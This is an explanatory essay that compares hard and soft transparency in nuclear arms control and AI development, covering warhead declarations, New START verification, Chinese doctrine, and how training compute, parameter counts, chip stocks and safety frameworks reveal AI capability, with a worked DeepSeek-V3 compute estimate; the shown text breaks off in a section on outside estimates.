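# Hard and soft transparency in AI development: technical figures versus safety frameworks and decision processes

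## How arms control separates figures from intentions

Hard transparency is the disclosure of countable technical facts about a powerful technology, such as how many warheads a state holds or how much computation a company used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Soft transparency is the disclosure of threat perceptions, intentions, decision-making and doctrine, meaning a stated policy on when and why an actor would use, build, release or hold back a capability. A government practises soft transparency when it explains whom it fears and under what conditions it would fire a nuclear weapon. An AI developer does so when it publishes which dangers it tests its models for, which results would make it hold a model back, and who in the company makes that decision.

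Outsiders who want to judge how dangerous an AI developer's work is can ask for technical figures or for its safety frameworks and decision processes, and the two provide different information. Arms control, in which rival states limit their weapons and reassure one another about them, has used the same distinction for much longer than AI policy has. Its history provides clear examples of both kinds of transparency and most of the arguments about which is worth having.

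The division between hard and soft transparency is better established than those names for it, and sources describe it in various ways. Zhou (2015), in *Paper shows transparency of military*, a newspaper article on a Chinese defence paper, wrote of "capabilities and intentions". Dunn (2019), in *Transparency*, defined the openness of nuclear states broadly, to include their policies and doctrines as well as their capabilities and activities. Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in Nuclear Forces, Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons, and Nuclear Strategy/Doctrine* makes the separation in its title.

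### Counting warheads

For the first two decades of their nuclear competition, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other very little about their arsenals. *Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (Podvig, 2012), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recounts how Americans in the 1950s lacked accurate information on Soviet long-range bombers and missiles and came to believe in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". This belief contributed to a large American build-up in the 1960s.

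The simplest remedy is for a government to publish its own warhead count. In 2010 the Obama administration declassified the size of the American stockpile, 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, along with the stockpile's history back to 1962. In 2021 the Biden administration released a new total of 3,750 warheads as of September 2020. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) cite both as cases of unilateral openness in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, written for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank. Their subject is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states.

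Between the two declarations, the stockpile shrank by 1,363 warheads, or about 27 per cent. The Los Angeles Times, covering the second release in *Just how many nuclear weapons does the U.S. have?* (2021), reported that the total had peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and was still slightly above 10,000 in 2003. Anyone can compare these figures with what American governments have promised under the NPT. The State Department wanted readers to do so, and according to Bugos (2021), a senior official presented the data as a record of progress towards the treaty's goals.

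In the same series, however, the stockpile rose from 3,785 warheads in 2018 to 3,805 in 2019 before it fell again. The rise could reflect a delay in retiring old warheads, a change of plan, or the date of the count, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which. A count also depends on what it includes. The American total covers active and inactive warheads. For this reason, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes a "stockpile", which excludes retired weapons awaiting dismantlement, from an "inventory", which includes them.

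Governments can stop publishing figures on their nuclear arsenals whenever they like. In its 2010 defence review, Britain gave two ceilings: fewer than 160 operationally available warheads and no more than 225 in total. In 2021 it announced that it would no longer give public figures for its operational stockpile or its deployed warheads and missiles. The first Trump administration had already refused to release American totals in 2019 and 2020. According to SIPRI, only three of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain and France) have ever declared the size of their stockpiles. Israel does not acknowledge that it has one. Hartwell and Spilman conclude that a government can make unilateral declarations without a long negotiation but can give them up just as easily, and that outsiders often cannot check them.

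A treaty makes figures harder to withhold. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). This limit is not comparable with the 3,750 above, because New START covered deployed strategic weapons, while the stockpile total also includes shorter-range weapons and warheads in storage. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and sent each other notifications in between. Each also conducted up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. The rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according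 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, described both countries as long accustomed to having their deployments "laid bare" to the other side.

These arrangements exist because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Podvig describes how two treaties dealt with this problem. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, capped the number of warheads that each multiple-warhead missile could carry, which left much uncertainty about the true total. START, from 1991, required each side to declare how many warheads went with each type of missile. Inspectors could then check the declaration, and each side also gave the other its telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The figures became more exact only as the two states gave each other more access.

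### Putting intentions first

China's government ranks openness about intentions above openness about figures. The State Council Information Office wrote in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that, in present conditions, transparency about intentions and policies is "of the most practical significance". It described China's no-first-use policy, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, as the most practical transparency measure. It also said that the Central Military Commission commands the nuclear force through a highly centralised process. It described the force's size without giving figures, calling the force "lean and effective" and its capabilities the minimum that national security requires.

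Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, quoted a Chinese statement from 2009 that openness about strategic intentions is "the most basic and important" sort, and observed that Beijing used its clear nuclear doctrine to deflect questions about the types and numbers of its weapons. Beijing's reasoning was that transparency favours the strong, because a weaker state that publishes its numbers reveals its weakness. Saunders and Rustici, in *Chinese Military Transparency*, found the same pattern in China's 2010 defence paper, which stressed strategic intentions and contained nothing about specific weapons systems or nuclear forces.

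China releases some hard information. In September 2024 it notified other countries before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and it has an agreement with Russia on such notices. These are confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust between rivals through information, notification or contact and are often voluntary. But Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, read the white paper's passage on transparency as a refusal to say more about the arsenal's capabilities and locations. Rust added that a sudden end to Chinese secrecy would not necessarily be good news, since it could accompany a move away from a defensive posture.

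This argument is partly an excuse for hiding numbers, but it has some merit, as American attempts to infer China's intentions from its estimated warhead numbers show. SIPRI described predictions by American military and intelligence agencies that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. These often came with claims about doctrine, such as that China would abandon its policy of a minimum deterrent or might adopt "launch on warning", which means firing back while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. SIPRI was wary, because many earlier American projections had proved exaggerated. The prediction about numbers has held up. By February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, China had gone from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. The claims about doctrine are much harder to settle, because China would be equally likely to build a bigger force if it had kept its policy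 but worried that too few of its weapons would survive a first strike, which is roughly how Rust reads the white paper.

That ambiguity also weakens China's position. If a government triples its arsenal while repeating an unchanged pledge, the pledge does little to help a rival decide which of the two explanations is correct.

Governments can also explain their doctrines to each other in private. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, do this in the P5 Process, a standing dialogue that began in 2009. The process is not based on a treaty, imposes no obligations and makes little of its work public. In the talks on doctrine, participants question each other about their policies and postures to check that they have understood each other's public statements. These talks were among the few parts of the process that continued after Russia's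 full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Opinions differ on what the talks have achieved. Officials from the five countries told the European Leadership Network in 2019 that the doctrine discussion was central to what they should be discussing. Dunn called it productive the same year, but reported a widespread view that the group's glossary of nuclear terms had achieved little. China, which led the work on two editions of that glossary, considers it a valuable reference. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the process has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament. None of this evidence is strong. The officials were judging their own work, and the talks have the more modest purpose of preventing misreadings, so the absence of treaties is a poor test of them.

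### How far explanation can go

Hartwell and Spilman argue from cases like these that numbers and declarations provide a necessary baseline but give little insight into the motives, intentions and decision-making that drive nuclear behaviour, where they see the greatest risk of misunderstanding. Under secrecy, potential adversaries tend to assume the worst. A published count can rule out some of those assumptions, such as that the other side has 10,000 warheads, but not the ones about what the other side means to do. Hartwell and Spilman propose treating dialogue as part of transparency, so that the recipient of a figure can ask for the reasons behind it and get a reply.

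Podvig is more doubtful about the reply. Most nuclear-weapon states already outline their policies in published doctrines and make long-term force plans public, but Podvig judges that transparency measures can rarely give reliable insight into how a state might use its weapons or develop its arsenal. Some uncertainty about future intentions would remain however open a state was. Transparency is therefore most useful for describing what exists now and what it can do, and that description builds confidence only if it is accurate and outsiders can check it.

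Some of this disagreement comes from different standards of success. Podvig asks whether an outsider could rely on a stated intention. Hartwell and Spilman ask whether adversaries understand each other better after talking, which can happen even if neither fully believes the other. A delegation may learn at a doctrine meeting that it had misunderstood a term or the purpose of a deployment, but it will still not know what the other government would do in a war. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that a published doctrine can replace figures, and much weaker against the idea that conversation makes figures easier to interpret.

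Figures and intentions also overlap a little in Podvig's own history. The two arms control treaties of 1972 limited strategic missiles and missile defences, and Podvig credits them with introducing some openness about how each state intended to develop its forces. A government that accepts a numerical ceiling also says something about its plans. By contrast, the reductions under START show how figures can leave intentions unclear. The United States made many of its reductions by taking warheads off missiles that stayed in service, whereas Russia mostly eliminated launchers. The United States therefore kept "upload potential", the ability to put stored warheads back on its missiles fairly quickly. Two states with the same number of deployed warheads could have very different prospects for rearming. More technical detail would expose that difference, but not whether the United States ever meant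 to use its upload potential.

### New START's commission, and the end of the treaty

New START came closer than most arrangements to combining the two kinds of transparency. Besides data exchanges and inspections, it set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body of American and Russian officials that had to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and more often if either side asked. It first met in March and April 2011. If one side found something puzzling in the other's data or conduct, its delegation could raise it there and hear an explanation. If the problem was in the rules, the delegations could agree on a new procedure, as long as it didn't change the treaty's substantive rights and obligations.

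Both governments used the commission to raise questions. Hartwell and Spilman cite successive American implementation reports that mention questions raised there, and Russian officials who have acknowledged asking about American conduct. The parties also used the commission to settle how much data they would share. At its third meeting, in early 2012, they agreed to exchange telemetry on one missile launch each from the previous year, and they continued to make such agreements in 2020, even though the pandemic prevented the commission from meeting. They also consulted there on releasing exchanged data to the public. In 2019 an American official said that talks had begun on whether new Russian weapons would count under the treaty, but did not say whether the talks took place in the commission.

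Most of this was narrow explanation. The delegations discussed how to count a launcher or read a clause, and the commission's tasks did not include discussing what either country wanted its arsenal for. The narrow focus probably helped, because each country could check the other's answer about a particular number against the next exchange of data but had no such check for an answer about strategy.

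The Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin America's 1967 ban on nuclear weapons, follows the same sequence but escalates more sharply. Member states report twice a year. If doubts arise, the treaty's agency can ask a government for supplementary information, and special inspections can follow.

New START's verification system broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed the next session, due in November 2022, in protest at American support for Ukraine, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Warhead counts then became less certain. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quoted an assessment that deployments "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. With inspectors on the ground and regular data to compare,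 the two sides could have raised that possible breach in the commission.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its central limits for another year, without verification, but the American government never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, as the Arms Control Association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Negotiations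 on a successor had still not begun in December.

Washington and Moscow can observe each other with their own satellites and intelligence services, but what they now give each other is mostly soft transparency. Russia has made a conditional promise about numbers, with no exchange of data to support it, and all three presidents have agreed to talk.

### Content, checking and audience

"Hard" and "soft" describe only the content of a disclosure, not whether anyone has verified it or who gets to see it. Verification means checking a disclosure against evidence that the discloser does not fully control. The nuclear cases do not support the common assumption that hard disclosures are verified and soft ones are public relations.

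Hartwell and Spilman offer a good tool for keeping these things apart. They treat transparency as a spectrum of information-sharing activities and put five questions to any example:

- **What** does the actor disclose? It may be materials, technical capabilities, the status of deployed forces, doctrine, or the procedures by which the actor makes decisions.
- **Who** takes part, and who receives the information? A state may act alone, with one partner or in a group, and may inform the public, a treaty partner or an international agency.
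- **Where** does the exchange happen, and under what mandate? A binding treaty, the expectations of an institution and a voluntary announcement are all possibilities.
- **When** does the information apply? It can concern the past, the present or plans for the future, and it can arrive once or continuously.
- **How** does the actor disclose it? The options run from an unverified declaration to verified data exchanges and technical monitoring.

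Whether a disclosure is hard or soft depends only on what is disclosed. The American figure of 3,750 warheads was hard and public, but most readers could not check it. The New START exchanges were also hard, but they went to a rival that could send inspectors, and the public saw only part of them. China's no-first-use pledge is soft and public. The five powers' doctrine talks are also soft, but almost entirely confidential.

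Verified soft disclosures are hard to find among these examples. Podvig's objection explains much of this, since no inspector can examine an intention. The objection applies less to decision-making, which leaves traces such as written orders, minutes and chains of command that an outsider could in principle inspect.

States also do not always want more disclosure. *Truth or Dare*, a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, describes governments that choose openness or ambiguity as the situation suits them. In a discussion of AI, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to a transparency-security trade-off, in which the information that proves compliance to a rival may also expose weaknesses or secrets.

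### The same division in AI

Training compute, a figure on the hard side of AI disclosure, is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.) A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

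Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and weights are the values those numbers have after training. The distinction matters for transparency because a company can disclose a figure, such as that a model has 400 billion parameters, without revealing a single weight. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so publishing them is closer to handing over a weapon than to declaring how many weapons one has.

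The main document for soft transparency is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, the level at which it acts, and what it then does. A risk report is a developer's assessment of the current level of severe risk from its models, with the evidence for that assessment.

| Content of the disclosure | Nuclear weapons | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: what exists | Warheads in the stockpile, deployed missiles | Chips in use, parameters in a model |
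| Hard: what the actor has done | Missile launches, flight-test data | Training compute in FLOP |
| Soft: threat perceptions | Account of adversaries and dangers | Severe risks named in a safety framework or assessed in a risk report |
| Soft: doctrine | No-first-use pledge | Conditions for releasing a model or holding it back |
| Soft: decision-making | Who can order a launch | Who can halt training or a release |

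A disclosure can contain a figure and still be soft. Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that it will run extra tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The sentence includes a number, but it discloses a policy, which is what the company says it will do. If the company then reports that its newest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it has disclosed a countable fact, and readers can tell that the extra tests are due. As with New START's ceilings and data exchanges, the number in the rule and the number in the report are much more useful together. In AI, too, a figure can be precise without anyone outside the company having checked it.

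*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach those who want verifiable limits on AI, calls the analogy methodological, not strategic. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A race in which the winner might gain a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination and is therefore fairly visible. But compute is only a warning indicator. Unlike a warhead count, which counts the weapons themselves, it measures what went into a model, and the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model as training methods improve.

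## What compute, parameter and chip figures reveal

Training compute, parameter counts and chip stocks measure inputs to AI development, so they indicate danger only to the extent that those inputs correlate with what the models can do. The inputs also need to be counted carefully, because two people with the same public facts about one model can arrive at compute figures that differ by a factor of 18.

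### Two ways to count training compute

Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first method counts the arithmetic that this learning requires:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model processes a token, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide of a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, adds that if a developer runs through the same data several times, each pass counts towards the total.

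The second method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Epoch AI estimates utilisation at around 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. It prefers the first method when enough information is available, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

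### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to try both methods. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gave a total of 671 billion parameters and a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that it contains many small sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Any one token therefore uses just 37 billion parameters. The others cost no arithmetic for that token, so 37 billion is the number that belongs in the formula:

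6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For the hardware method, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI training runs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek staff, reports measured speeds of 385 to 432 trillion operations per second on each chip, depending on how one counts part of the work. These speeds are 39 to 44 per cent of the chip's peak and imply a total of 3.9 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

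The hardware figure is 18 to 32 per cent higher than the first one, and two things account for much of the gap. First, the GPU-hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Without them, the range falls to between 3.7 and 4.1 × 10^24. Second, the factor of 6 leaves out the work of comparing each token with others, which does not depend on the number of parameters. Zhao and colleagues put the total at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, their figure gives 3.7 × 10^24, which matches the low end of the reduced hardware range.

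The elapsed time fits too. Zhao and colleagues recorded about 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek reported for this stage. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other and with ordinary engineering, but they are weaker evidence that the numbers are true, since nearly every input came from DeepSeek.

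Using the headline figure of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a training compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too high. This error would matter legally because the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. V3 used about a third of that amount, but the wrong parameter count would put it at six times the threshold. Comparing models by total parameters leads to similar errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than V3 but uses all of them for every token, and according to Zhao and colleagues it needs almost ten times as much training compute per token.

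DeepSeek priced the GPU-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Compute figures usually exclude such work. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common measure as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. A compute figure can therefore be correct and still cover only a small part of what a company spent on developing the model.

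The hardware method can also be used to estimate how much training a given number of chips makes possible. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, which is within the range that DeepSeek's staff measured, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need almost four years at the same speed per chip. Knowing the rough size of a developer's cluster is therefore enough to rule out some claims about what it trained.

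### What compute predicts about capability

Compute matters because of scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between a model's performance and the parameters, data and computation that go into it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then described the link to compute with a simple equation:

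C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. With the researchers' average estimate of k, 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a tenfold increase in compute adds a little over a third of the gap between them. The estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, because the method requires models that share a training recipe but differ in scale.

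*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much compute explains the differences in performance between models. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effects of compute, release date and developer on their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best-performing models, but explained only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809.

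Much of the rest came from differences between individual models. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a test of difficult mathematics, it would have needed 186 times as much. The mathematics gap is more worrying for judging risk, because the dangers that developers test for depend on particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, and a developer can train a model specifically for a skill. A model that used a thousand times the compute of another from the same year is almost certainly more capable. If it used only three times as much, the compute figures are little help in judging which model is better overall, and even less help in judging which is better at something dangerous.

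### Better algorithms and data

In the equation above, b rises over time as developers find better methods and better training data, so the same capability takes less compute. The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no change) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of 2 to 6, and reports that the compute that goes into the largest models grows by a factor of about 5 a year.

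*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Its measure differs slightly from the others. It tracks the least compute anyone has since used to match each level of capability that a model has already reached. This is the relevant rate for a government that wants to know how soon a smaller developer could match today's leaders. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and can take very little compute to train, and this probably explains part of the difference.

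These estimates are less independent than they look. Anson Ho wrote the Epoch AI article and led the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and MIRI used Epoch AI's compute data. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier papers found. Still, every approach suggests that compute requirements fall several times over each year, though the uncertainty about the rate matters in practice. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^24 in 2027 if requirements fall tenfold a year, but 2.5 × 10^25 if they only halve each year.

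It is also unclear whether small developers benefit as much as large ones from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured gains to two changes: the move to the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. A decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, compared with more than 3,000 for large models. If this holds, small developers gain less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extends the results to a scale 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better data, which the paper did not test. Mertens and colleagues found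 large savings among small models, with the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score falling 50-fold over roughly two years.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then refine it, and one of the main techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in refinement. From around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

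GPT-5 is the clearest case in which ranking models by training compute would put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09.

The same two sources allow a rough calculation for another OpenAI model, o3. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. With k at 0.168, that increase should have added about 0.18 points, but o3 scored 0.91 points more than GPT-4, so compute on its own accounts for perhaps a fifth of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues found a share of 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier, and the main reason for the difference is probably timing. Their data end in March 2025, and their top performer was GPT-4.5, which came from a very large pre-training run. Their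 result describes the period when developers improved models mostly by making them bigger, and it is risky to apply it to the period since.

Reinforcement learning also barely changes a model's compute total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) notes that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it to produce R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pre-train V3.

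The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning is likely to grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They used small models that learned chess, where a computer can check every move. They pre-trained the models on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, and tried 36 combinations of the two stages. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew. Chess puzzles are very different from the work of a large language model, although a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar link between the stages.

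They also found that a model's performance in pre-training was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* likewise found that the early part of a reinforcement learning run closely predicts the final result. Outsiders can therefore still learn a good deal from compute figures, provided that the developer reports each stage separately, because a single total mixes two kinds of training with very different returns.

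### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reported that, for reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning and costs much less to run.

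DeepSeek-V3 is partly a product of distillation, because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to it from a model in its R1 series during post-training. The whole post-training stage took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2 per cent of the total, and the published costs cover only V3's own training. Epoch AI raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a model's compute figure should include the compute used to train its teacher. Leaving the teacher out makes a distilled model appear to have needed very little compute, while including it counts the same computation again for every model distilled from it.

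Adapting an existing model takes even less compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Someone can therefore change how another company's model behaves, including how readily it helps with something harmful, while adding almost nothing to the model's compute figure.

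### Extra computation at the time of use

A finished model can also perform better if it uses more computation on each question, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately takes only 10^24 in one that does extra work on each question. The size of the real effect is hard to isolate because reasoning models usually combine longer thinking with more reinforcement learning. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, but that improvement reflects both changes together.

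The practical difficulty is that inference computation is a setting rather than a fixed property of the model. Ho and colleagues have to list some models with their thinking budget, such as Claude Opus 4 "(16K thinking)". A developer could help outsiders interpret its test results by reporting how much computation it allowed, but a customer with more money could then spend more. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance should include inference computation as well as training computation. That seems right in principle, though the developer would have to estimate a maximum rather than count the computation used.

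### Chips and data-centre power

Training compute describes an existing model. A developer's stock of chips gives some idea of what it could build next, and electricity is a convenient way to estimate that stock. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, and its server and cooling roughly double that. By Epoch AI's formula, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 140 megawatts if they were H100s.

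OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity in terms of power over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI equates the last figure to about 1.7 million H100s. Over those two years, OpenAI's power use grew nine- to tenfold and its computing capacity about 17-fold, presumably because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A power figure therefore also needs a note on which chips the power runs.

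A company's chip total does not show whether the chips are used for one very large training run, hundreds of small ones, or serving many customers. At the speed in the earlier example, OpenAI's whole fleet could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. But in 2025 the company split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), and Epoch AI estimates that most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

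Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the chips a developer owns from those it uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an inventory based on ownership would attribute some chips to the wrong developer. Even complete disclosure by the leading developers would leave out much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

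Capacity figures are best at showing direction and scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That increase is a good reason to expect much larger training runs, though nobody could infer a particular model from it.

### Parameter counts and released weights

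A parameter count on its own helps estimate how much computation a model takes to train and run, and how many facts it can store. The computation depends largely on the number of parameters that each token uses, which is 37 billion for V3. The total number, 671 billion for V3, is a better guide to how many facts the model can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that among mixture-of-experts models, the total predicted factual knowledge considerably better than the number in use.

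The parameter count also helps explain why one model beats another. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) points out that, without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has found a better algorithm, collected better data or built a much bigger model. The difference matters to rivals and regulators, since anyone with enough chips can build a bigger model, while a better algorithm may let others get the same performance with fewer chips.

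Releasing the weights, by contrast, gives others the model itself. DeepSeek published all 671 billion of V3's trained values, which fill about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Zhao and colleagues describe a server costing about $10,000 that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second, faster than most people read. Someone who buys that server can use a model that took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train without paying for the training. They can also fine-tune it for a fraction of the original cost and use it to train other models.

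Released weights let anyone count a model's parameters, see how the model combines them and test what it can do. They do not show the number of training tokens, so the compute figure still depends on what the developer reports. A release is also permanent, because a developer that stops publishing weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, when Britain stopped announcing its operational warhead stockpile, other governments were left with an old figure that grew less useful each year.

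The case for disclosing a model's parameter count is therefore separate from the case for releasing its weights. If a developer withholds the weights for safety reasons, those reasons do not by themselves justify withholding the count.

### How well outsiders can estimate withheld figures

When developers don't publish these figures, outsiders try to estimate them. Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three classes according to how much the developer has published. The least precise class relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts such as training time and hardware. It includes GPT-4, for which Epoch AI had to use second-hand reports.

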